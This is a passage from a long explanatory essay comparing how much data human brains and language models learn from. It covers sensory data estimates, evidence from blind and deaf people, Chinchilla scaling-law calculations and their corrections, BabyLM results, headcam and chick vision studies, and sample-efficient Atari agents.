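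The main objection to the large counts is that most sensory input is repetitive. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen calls the raw sensory bitrate "meaningless" and gives the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a computer screen. At ten megabits per second, an hour of this would supply 900 million tokens, more than Frank's upper bound for the language a person takes in by age twenty. Branwen says that attempts to measure an image's content usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that small models learn images easily.

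The interviewer Lex Fridman suggested to LeCun that a byte of text may teach a learner more than a byte of vision, because language is already compressed. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* replies that training text is repetitive too. It is, but usually much less so than visual data. English carries about one bit of information per character, so text stored at eight bits per character could shrink by a factor of eight. Xie and Alanwar describe systems that redraw a realistic picture from a caption and a rough sketch of its content, using as little as 0.003 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour photograph.

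The redrawn picture differs from the original, though, and a compression program that has to preserve every pixel saves much less. Xie and Alanwar report that a language model could compress small pieces of photographs only to 43% of their original size. Much of the detail missing from the redrawn picture is unpredictable, and hardly anyone needs it. In LeCun's example of a camera panning across a room, a viewer can predict that there will be a wall, but not the texture of the carpet.

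Some raw sensory data is predictable, such as a wall that looks the same from one second to the next, and some is unpredictable but useless, such as the exact weave of a carpet. Both are reasons to discount the raw total, but neither justifies counting only language, because a child also sees things that are unpredictable and useful. The first time a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out at the other end, the child may learn something about objects that no one has explained.

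How much less predictable data should count also depends on what the learner already knows. An adult who has seen many cups fall can ignore another one, but a baby who hasn't yet learned that cups fall learns something from each. Repetition also makes general learning possible. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a learner can only memorise it, as Morris and colleagues' models did.

### People born blind or deaf

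Patel and Branwen both argue that being born without a major sense does not greatly damage general intelligence, as it should if the quantity of sensory data were what made people intelligent. Patel says blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, while Branwen says more cautiously that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal.

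The studies of blind children broadly support them, although many are small. *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* tested eight children born blind and thirteen born with low vision. Their verbal comprehension scores averaged 108, compared with a general average of 100. However, the researchers had recruited only children with no other disability, and a verbal test can't show whether other kinds of reasoning had suffered. The children did represent numbers differently, as the title indicates.

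Language develops well without sight, but often more slowly. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), which concerns language models trained on about as many words as a child encounters, notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty. It also cites evidence that seeing what words refer to speeds up learning. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, most blind children have smaller vocabularies than sighted children of the same age. Even so, toddlers born blind or deaf use words for things they can't perceive.

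*Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that children born blind are also slower to develop joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing, and to understand what other people see and believe. Vision probably helps because sighted babies can follow a parent's gaze.

Findings on blind people's spatial ability are mixed. *Adults’ spatial scaling of tactile maps* summarises research in which people blind from an early age usually did as well as sighted people, often by using words or a sense of movement instead of mental pictures. *The Sensation-Cognition Interface* describes a harder task, in which people listened to a moving sound and identified the shape of its path. Early-blind adults struggled with this, but people who had lost their sight later did not. People therefore seem to learn something from early vision that later experience doesn't fully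 replace.

Some blind children have much more serious difficulties, but blindness may not be the cause. *Oculocutaneous albinism* calls the research on children with visual impairments "dated and scarce" and compares two conditions. Studies of children with albinism, which impairs sight, found no intellectual deficits. In Leber's congenital amaurosis, a disease of the retina, about half the patients had a cognitive disability, probably because the condition also involves brain abnormalities.

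Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. But children who grow up among fluent signers may take in about as much language as hearing children, in signs instead of spoken words. Xie and Alanwar note that signing activates the same areas of the brain that hearing people use for speech.

Too little language can do more harm than a lack of sound. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after they came together at a newly expanded school, and later groups of children made it more complex. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which adults who had learned only the early form as children did worse on tests of whether they understood that someone else held a false belief. Their language lacked some ways to talk about thoughts, so the kind of language may have mattered more than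 the number of signs they saw.

The evidence from deafblind people consists mainly of individual histories. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words spelled into her hand, and graduated from college in 1904. Decades earlier, Laura Bridgman, who lost both senses at about two, learned to read and write in a similar way. Both had seen and heard long enough to learn a good deal, and both had exceptional teaching. Larger studies of people deafblind from birth would be hard to interpret because common causes, such as rubella in pregnancy, can also damage the brain.

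These cases show that high intelligence doesn't require a lifetime of visual data. Sensory data may still be important, because touch and language may supply much of the same structure. A blind child can learn by touch that a cup is hollow, that it falls when released and that it is still there after a few minutes, just as a sighted child learns these facts by looking. According to *Oculocutaneous albinism*, most visually impaired children learn by the age of three to reach for an object they can only hear, which lets them explore much as sighted children do.

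Words can teach people a surprising amount of what others learn through sight. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, size and texture of animals, and differ most about their colour. People born blind also share sighted people's understanding of why objects have the colours they do. Learning without sight may still take more effort. *Impact of visual impairment severity on working memory and executive function* suggests that a blind child may have to hold more in working memory, because hearing and touch deliver information one piece at a time, whereas sight shows a whole scene at once.

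The other senses also carry a lot of raw data. Xie and Alanwar reproduce estimates from the 1980s of 10⁷ bits per second for vision, 10⁶ for touch and 10⁵ each for hearing and smell. On these figures, a person born blind loses about nine-tenths of all sensory input. Touch alone would still supply nearly ten trillion tokens by adulthood, though there is no modern measurement of the whole sense of touch to check this against. Branwen argues that sensory bandwidth can't be critical, because blind people have normal intelligence. But a learner might lose nine-tenths of its data and do only slightly worse, especially if the rest covers the same facts. Nobody grows up with language but no senses, so these cases can't show whether language alone would be enough.

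### What counts as a data point

A token is a natural data point for a language model because the model makes one prediction per token and learns from the error. The brain has no obvious equivalent. Hinton, like Davidson and Houlden, counts one data point per second, which gives about a billion in thirty years. Counting each time the eyes come to rest, about three times a second, gives a billion by adulthood. Counting one data point per second from every fibre in one optic nerve would give nearly 4 × 10¹⁴ by adulthood, enough to turn a shortage of data per synapse into a surplus.

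Even for text, the number of data points depends on the unit. A 750-word article contains about a thousand tokens, or about 4,500 characters. A model that reads one character at a time would get more than four times as many data points from it as a model that reads tokens, but would not learn four times as much.

Bits are less neutral than they look, because the number of bits in a message depends on how well the receiver can predict it. Zheng and Meister list about 13 bits per second for understanding spoken English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. The lower figure assumes a listener who uses the whole context to predict what comes next, while the higher one is based on much less context. A baby who knows no English can predict even less, so the same sentence contains more information for the baby than for its parents.

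A fair comparison should at least count data the same way for a child and a language model. A model's token count includes every repeated phrase and predictable word in its training text. If we likewise count everything that reaches the brain, a four-year-old has received around 10¹³ tokens through the optic nerve, comparable to the training data of a large model. If we count only what is new to the learner, both totals fall, and the child's probably falls much further.

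Which rule is more useful depends on the skill. Words are a sensible unit for comparing how people and models learn vocabulary, but they are almost useless for explaining how a child learns to catch a ball. To compare the brain as a whole with a model, we would need to know how many tokens of text are worth as much to a learner as a minute of ordinary experience, and nobody has measured that.

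## What scaling laws say about a network the size of the brain

The claim that the brain is undertrained depends on a law relating synapses to data, as well as on counts of each. People who make this claim usually have in mind the law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its language model Chinchilla.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

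L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The toy law in the first section has the same form, but both its exponents are one half. E is again the unpredictability of text. A/N^α is the penalty for a small network, and B/D^β is the penalty for little data. Their sum is the reducible loss, the part that a larger network or more data could remove.

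DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.052 and a data penalty of 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.993. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation but had only 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is higher, at 0.083, but its data penalty is only 0.163, so its predicted loss is 1.936. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher answered 60.0%.

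The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter came from two simpler methods. In one, the team trained networks of each size for four lengths of time and noted which size reached the lowest loss for each amount of computation. In the other, they fixed nine amounts of computation and varied the network's size. Both methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. By the first method, a network with a billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion.

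The rule only minimises loss for a fixed amount of training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train many models on far more data than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run after training. A network can therefore depart from the rule for good reasons.

### Corrections to the constants

DeepMind's published formula did not agree with its rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of points in one of DeepMind's graphs, and found that the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula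 worse, raising the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They bring the formula's ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter, but this estimate is very uncertain. For models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, any ratio between 4 and 40 is consistent with the data.

More recent work questions the form of the equation as well. The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties, so the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on how much data the network has. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that it does. The additive formula was accurate when size and data were in balance, but its errors reached several percent when one was much larger than the other. The team proposed

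L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. On their main data, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. For the largest runs in their own set, which they had left out of the fit, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The improvement was much smaller on DeepMind's original measurements, where k was closer to 1.

The constants also depend on the text and on which networks researchers train. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the value of A for Wikipedia text was 4.26 million with one selection of training runs and 239 with another. Formulas with such different constants can fit the same runs about equally well and still give very different predictions for a network far outside their range.

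### The verdict for 10¹⁴ parameters

At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should have 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The estimates of human data in the previous section fall on both sides of this number. The last column of the table uses the refitted constants:

| What counts as data | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compared with the rule | Data penalty as share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
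| Words heard and read by adulthood | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.000002 | 10 million times too few | 99.7% |
| One data point per second for thirty years | 10⁹ | 0.00001 | 2 million times too few | 99.4% |
| Language and a condensed account of the senses | 10¹¹ | 0.001 | 20,000 times too few | 97% |
| Signals in the optic nerve over thirty years | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 | 12.5 times too few | 67% |
| Signals at all the sense organs over thirty years | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 300 | 15 times more than needed | 23% |

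Whether the brain is undertrained for its size depends on what counts as data. It has had seven orders of magnitude less than the recommended amount under the scaling rule if only words count, but more than that amount if every signal at the sense organs counts.

Using another version of the law changes the recommendation much less. For 10¹⁴ parameters, the refitted formula gives 1.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, while DeepMind's original constants, before rounding, give 2.6 × 10¹⁶. The two sets of constants from Videau and colleagues give roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹⁶. A brain with 2 × 10⁸ tokens has far too few under every version, but the result at the top of the table is less secure, because 3 × 10¹⁶ tokens is only slightly more than the higher recommendations.

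At the low count, the formula implies that nearly all the synapses are wasted. The predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.007 + 1.917 = 3.741

Doubling the data would lower this loss by 0.43, while doubling the number of parameters would lower it by only 0.0014. A network with a thousandth as many parameters would have a loss only 0.065 higher, and 10% more data would make up the difference. A compute-optimal network could reach the same loss as the brain-sized one with 54 million parameters, about as many as the smallest networks Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and 1.4 billion tokens. It would take about 260,000 times less computation. With 10⁹ data points instead of 2 × 10⁸, the reduction is about 50,000-fold, which agrees with the four or five orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden inferred.

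### How much data extra parameters can save

The brain's size might explain why people learn from so few words. Patel considers a version of this idea in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He puts the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion, so models might become as data-efficient as people after growing another 10 to 100 times. He responds that, under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by only a limited amount.

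The limit follows from the definition of compute-optimal. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget who adds 1% more parameters has to give up about 1% of the data. The extra parameters reduce the size penalty by about α percent, and the lost data raises the data penalty by about β percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

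The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can then rise by the same amount without changing the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that the infinite network needs, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and rearranging gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The answer depends only on the two exponents. In the toy law, both are one half, so the answer is 2² = 4. This is why the infinite network in the first section still needed a quarter of the data. The same equation holds for the formula in *Skaling*, because two networks with the same loss must have the same total inside the brackets, whatever the value of k.

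| Fitted law | α | β | Largest possible saving of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, runs from an earlier study | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel puts the saving at about tenfold and says that other constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true of all the fits above, but the form of the equation doesn't guarantee it. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be about a thousandfold. The argument therefore relies on exponents that researchers have measured only for networks much smaller than the brain.

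With the refitted constants, making a compute-optimal network 20 times larger, for example from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion, reduces the data it needs by a factor of about four. Any further increase in size, however large, would reduce the data by less than another factor of two.

Patel believes that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than current models. For example, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting sixteen years of everyday experience, he says, the teenager has needed at least three or four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving cars. If size accounts for a factor of seven, something else has to account for a further factor of about 140 if people are a thousand times more data-efficient, or about 140,000 if they are a million times more data-efficient.

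The limit applies only to networks that start out compute-optimal. A small network trained on a huge amount of text has a large size penalty, so extra parameters can save much more data. For example, the refitted formula implies that an infinitely large network would need about 180 times less data to match a network with 10 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. That is still more than 100 billion tokens, over 500 times as many as a person hears and reads. Patel's assumption is reasonable for the models he has in mind, since 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion parameters is exactly 20 tokens per parameter.

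Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. His calculation does show that the number of synapses can't explain a thousandfold difference between two learners that follow the same law. The size of the difference is less certain, because the estimate treats words as the relevant data and compares a person with a model that has learned far more facts than any person.

We can check this by comparing how well people and models predict text. If someone who knows English well predicts it at one bit per character, their loss is about 3.1 per token. The refitted formula implies that a compute-optimal network would need around 4 billion tokens to reach this loss, only 20 times as many as a person gets. If the person's figure is 0.8 bits per character, the network would need about 24 billion, or 120 times as many. These estimates are rough, because the text and the tokens differ from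 those in DeepMind's experiments, but they suggest that people are not especially good at predicting the next word. Their advantage seems to lie mostly in what they can do with the language they have learned, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't measure.

### Does the law apply to brains?

DeepMind derived its law by training transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, on text. A brain has a different structure and learns from a different kind of data, probably by a different method. Its size and data are also far outside the range of the experiments. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest one DeepMind used for the fit. A person's experience amounts to 1/25 of the smallest training set if counted in words, or 60,000 times the largest if counted in signals at the sense organs.

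The brain's balance between size and data is even more unusual. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar amounts of computation. A brain trained only on words would have a ratio 200,000 times lower. The formula is least reliable for networks with few tokens per parameter, and at the low count the brain is the most extreme case to which anyone has tried to apply it.

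Another reason for caution is that an earlier scaling law gives a very different answer. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published what was the leading law before Chinchilla. They recommended making the network 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger for each tenfold increase in computation. GPT-3, also from OpenAI in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Scaling it up to 10¹⁴ parameters by the older law gives about 3 trillion tokens, several hundred times fewer than the Chinchilla rule gives. Both teams studied the same kind of network and data.

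A deeper problem is that the unit of data is arbitrary. DeepMind counted tokens, but a language model processes many tokens at once, so a passage of a thousand tokens could just as well count as one data point. The rule would then recommend one data point for every 50 parameters, even though the networks and their exponents would be the same and only B would change. A scaling law describes how loss changes as one kind of system gets larger or is trained on more data. It doesn't give the right ratio of data to parameters for another kind of system.

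Suppose the brain follows the refitted formula with the same exponents, but with a B of about 5.7 instead of 2,085. It would then learn as much from each data point as a language model learns from 10 million tokens, and 2 × 10⁸ data points would be about right for 10¹⁴ synapses. Nobody has measured B for a brain, so we can't rule this out. The conclusion that the brain is undertrained by seven orders of magnitude assumes that a person learns no more from a word than a transformer does.

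The number of parameters is ambiguous too, because some models use only part of their network for each token. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists NLLB, a translation model that has 55 billion parameters but uses only 3.7 billion at a time. It was trained on 6.6 tokens per parameter, or 97 per parameter in use. Most neurons in the brain are fairly quiet at any given moment, so there too we could count all the synapses or only those in use. Assuming that about one synapse in 32 is in use, and allowing for the extra data that such sparse networks need per active parameter, one informal estimate is 2.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, close to the original figure.

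Repetition also complicates the token count. DeepMind's networks were trained on most of their text only once, so the Chinchilla formula doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. People reread books, retell stories and go over events in their minds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes networks limited to 200 million tokens of web text, the number Patel gives for a person. With standard methods, too much repetition or too many parameters made these networks worse, an effect the Chinchilla formula can't represent. Better training methods fixed part of the problem.

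If we apply the law at the low count, some of its predictions are hard to believe. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person. By the formula, a child with a thousandth of the usual number of synapses could learn as much from language as other children after hearing 10% more of it. The formula also predicts very large differences between people. Frank's estimates of the language a person takes in by the age of twenty run from about 40 million tokens to 500 million. The refitted formula gives losses of 5.3 and 3.2 for these amounts, so the person who took in more language would typically give the correct next word about eight times the probability. No one has tested adults from the two extremes in this way. But Frank's observation that children who hear little language can still learn the rules of a new game suggests that their ability to reason doesn't decline that steeply.

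### Short of data, or on a different law

There are two broad explanations for why the brain has so many synapses but learns from so few words. One is that people are short of data, so the brain compensates with a very large number of synapses and sits far from the most efficient balance between synapses and data. The other is that the brain follows a different scaling law, under which it needs much less data. Both could be partly true.

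People often need fewer examples than machines, but the size of their brains alone could give them up to about a sevenfold advantage. A larger advantage would suggest that brains follow a different scaling law. The self-driving comparison suggests that the advantage is larger, if its figures are even roughly right.

People may also get better data than language models do. A child can pick up an unfamiliar object, ask what it is called, and try again when something goes wrong. A language model can't choose the order of its training text, which repeats common facts many times. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is of higher quality. This effect seems too small to explain a shortfall of millions of tokens for each one a person gets, but it does show that the best ratio depends on the data.

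Data efficiency mattered more in the evolution of brains than in the development of AI. Until recently, AI developers had plenty of text and were limited mainly by computation, while an animal can't get more experience than its lifetime allows. We should therefore expect brains to use data more efficiently than transformers, but we can't infer from this by how much.

Related animals with similar eyes probably receive similar amounts of visual data per second, yet some have much larger visual areas than others. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the extra neurons must have been useful for evolution to keep them. At the low count, increasing the brain from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synapses lowers the loss by only 0.008 under the formula, which would hardly justify the extra food. Either the brain gets far more useful data than the count of words implies, or it follows a different scaling law, in which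 extra synapses help more. The comparison isn't perfect, because larger-brained animals often live longer and so take in more data, and they may use some of the extra neurons for purposes other than learning.

### Why evolution might build an undertrained brain

Even if the Chinchilla law applied to brains, natural selection would not necessarily produce the compute-optimal balance. Doubling a neural network's training data takes as much computation as doubling its parameters. But for an animal, as the first section explained, a longer childhood may reduce fitness more than a larger brain does, which would favour extra synapses over extra data.

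The balance between data and synapses is best for the animal when 1% more of either would lower the loss by the same amount relative to the resources it takes. With 10¹⁴ synapses and 2 × 10⁸ tokens, the formula gives a drop in loss of 0.0070 for 1% more data and 0.000023 for 1% more synapses. The brain would therefore be at the best balance only if 1% more data took about 310 times the resources of 1% more synapses.

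That is hard to accept. The brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, so a brain 1% larger would need about 0.2% more food. Suppose this reduced the number of surviving offspring by 0.1%. Then 1% more data, equivalent to about two extra months of childhood, would have to reduce the number by 31%. Two extra months can't have been that dangerous, even for our ancestors.

Children can also get more data without a longer childhood. Some hear ten times as much language as others in the same number of years. If words were as valuable as the formula implies, selection should have favoured parents who talked to their children constantly, since talking takes little food and carries little risk.

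The argument is much more plausible with larger estimates of human data. At 10¹¹ tokens, extra data would have to be about 32 times as harmful as extra synapses, which still seems too high. At 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens, the estimate for the optic nerve, it would have to be only about twice as harmful. Doubling the length of childhood could easily be twice as harmful as doubling the size of the brain, so this difference could explain why a brain has about a tenth of the recommended data, but not why it has a ten-millionth.

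## How well machines learn from small amounts of data

If the brain follows a much better scaling law than artificial networks do, a network trained on only as much data as a child gets should do far worse than the child. Researchers have tested this with text, video and games. The networks often do better than we would expect given the enormous training sets of commercial models, although each test covers only a small part of what a person learns.

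### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. A harder track allows only 10 million. The organisers supply a collection of text that entrants may use. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), it includes 29 million words from recordings of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia.

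In most of the tests, a model has to choose between sentences. BLiMP, a test of grammar, uses pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. EWoK tests everyday knowledge in a similar way, by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to the sentence that fits a situation. In another test, a model is given a description of objects going into and out of boxes and has to identify what each box contains. In 2025 the organisers added measures of how human-like the models are, such as whether they give low probabilities to the words that people read slowly. The 2026 tests, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), also compare the order in which models and children learn words.

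*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning models in the first challenge scored higher than Llama 2 on the organisers' tests. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, some 15,000 times the BabyLM limit. Entrants had an advantage because they could design their models with these tests in mind, but the result still shows that a model can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 challenge had also learned a wide range of constructions, which are patterns that carry a meaning of their own, such as "the bigger, the better".

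The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words. In its designers' own tests, it chose the grammatical sentence about 86% of the time after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million. Individual people score about 89%. The gap is much larger on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, where GPT-BERT scored about 58%, people score about 95%, and guessing gives 50%.

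Some text-only entries beat GPT-BERT in 2025, even though a new rule limited models to about ten passes through the text. The best entries changed the network's structure or its training task. Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner on language tasks kept adjusting which words it hid during training, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which had 18 teams, networks of a kind usually trained to fill in gaps won all three tracks. This task may suit small collections of text because a program can hide different words each time, which makes several exercises from the same sentence.

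Attempts to make training more like childhood have been less successful. Many teams ordered their text from easy to difficult, but this was rarely the best approach. Other teams added pictures or had a larger "teacher" model correct the smaller one's writing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no model with a teacher beat the best text-only models, and no model with pictures beat the organisers' baselines. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings, though, so these results don't show that seeing and conversation are useless to children.

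The most important remaining difference is in learning from instructions. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test this ability in BabyLM models but found that the models were trained on too little data to show it reliably. They cite evidence that the mechanism needed for it appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, about 20 to 40 times the number in 100 million words. The organisers therefore give each model extra training for tasks such as answering questions. Frank's example of the board game suggests that children can learn from instructions after far fewer words, so models trained on about as many words as a child encounters still lack one of the abilities that help people learn quickly.

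### A child's camera and a chick's first week

BabyLM's main tracks leave out everything a child sees. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on the head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life over that period and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

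Their model had one network for images and another for words. Training made the representations of a frame and an utterance more similar if the two had occurred at the same moment, and less similar if they had not. The training data did not label which object a word referred to, but if "ball" often accompanied frames with a ball in them, the model could gradually connect the two.

The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from the same child's recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 27%. On 64 categories of object photographed against a plain background, the original model was right only 35% of the time, so it had trouble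 recognising objects outside the child's home.

A general learning method can therefore learn some words from a very small part of a child's experience. But the researchers gave the model written transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound, and they mostly tested it on names for visible things. Many two-year-olds know several hundred words and can combine them into short sentences.

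Experiments with animals allow a closer match, because researchers can control everything the animal sees. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compared artificial networks with chicks that hatched in darkness and grew up alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle while the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, so a chick that recognised its object would spend more time near it. The chicks did well with all eleven new angles, although a new angle could change the image more than a new object did.

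Pandey and colleagues then built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a virtual camera around it. They collected 80,000 small images for each of the four combinations of object and viewing angle that the chicks had grown up with. Each set amounts to a little over two hours of viewing at ten images per second. They trained vision transformers, which apply the usual design of language models to patches of a picture, on these images. The training made the network's descriptions of two images more similar if the images were less than a third of a second apart, since they probably showed the same thing.

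To test a network, the researchers froze it and used labelled images to train one further layer to tell the two objects apart. The networks did at least as well as the chicks when this layer was trained on views from eleven ranges of angles and tested on a twelfth. They were about level with the chicks when it was trained on only one range. Convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole picture, did 7.3% better than the main vision transformer. They start with a useful assumption about images that transformers have to learn.

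This is good evidence that a general learning method can match a newborn animal at one visual task in the same surroundings. It is weaker evidence about data efficiency, because nobody knows how many images a chick learns from. Pandey and colleagues estimate about 430,000 on the first day, if the brain learns ten times a second and the chick sleeps half the time. On that estimate, the network would have needed less data than the chick. But the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. A version of the network without labels still did significantly better than chance.

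### Two hours of Atari

Learning to act usually requires more data than learning to recognise things, because a program also has to discover which actions pay off. In 2015, DeepMind's program DQN learned Atari video games from about 38 days of play per game. A later test called Atari 100k allows only 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. Each move lasts four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so this is

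100,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 6,700 seconds

or just under two hours. The usual human scores for comparison come from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Researchers convert a program's score to a scale on which random play is 0 and the tester is 1.

EfficientZero (2021) was the first program to beat the tester on average under this limit, with a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09. Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), reached 2.43 and 1.29. Both use a learned world model. One network turns the screen into a compact description, and another predicts how each possible move would change that description and how many points it would earn. Before each move, the program uses the model to try out sequences of moves, then picks the move that seems to lead to the best result. Training brings the predictions closer to what happened in the games. It also teaches the program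 to favour good moves immediately that it would otherwise find only by searching. As the model improves, the program uses it to search again from positions in old games, so it can learn more from the same two hours of play.

Results varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. EfficientZero V2 beat the tester in 15 of the 26 games. In Asterix it scored about 62,000 to the tester's 8,500, but in Private Eye it scored 100 to the tester's 70,000. The tester beat all the leading programs in nine games, most of which require a player to explore a large area or do many things in the right order before earning points. Unlike the program, which starts with random parameters, a person brings years of experience to such games.

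World models have also worked in Minecraft, a much more complicated game. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised entirely inside its simulation. It was the first program to obtain diamonds, which requires a long series of steps, without practising in the real game. Most people need far less than 2,500 hours to find a diamond, so the program was much less data-efficient than a human player.

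Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, objects to counting only real experience in these comparisons. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which played about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that even if it needed only 100 games with a real simulator and could simulate the rest internally, he would still regard the 40 million games as an important fact about how it learns. When people go over a game in their minds, they stop paying attention to their surroundings, so their imagined practice replaces other experience instead of adding to it.

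EfficientZero tries 50 imagined moves before each real one, so two hours of play involve five million imagined moves, which would take about 93 hours to play. Searching again through old games adds many more. Byrnes is right to count them all when measuring how quickly the program improves with practice, real or imagined. But when a mistake could break a robot or kill an animal, the number of real attempts is mainly what matters.

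His point about attention applies less to sleep. Brain cells in sleeping rats repeat patterns from earlier journeys through a maze, often many times faster than the original, and this takes no time away from waking experience. In the online discussion where Byrnes raised his objection, another participant suggested that most human mental simulation might be unconscious and much faster than real life, which Byrnes found implausible. Nobody has measured how much imagined practice a person gets, so we can't say how counting all practice would change the comparison.

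### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

*Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford, cites estimates that the computation used for training grows fourfold each year while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%. The team therefore asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of text, the amount a person encounters, and unlimited computation.

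The simplest method is to repeat the text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes are nearly as useful as the same amount of new text, but further passes add less and less. With enough repetition, a network starts to overfit, memorising details of its training text and getting worse at predicting new text. A larger network can overfit sooner. With ordinary methods, the Stanford team's network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

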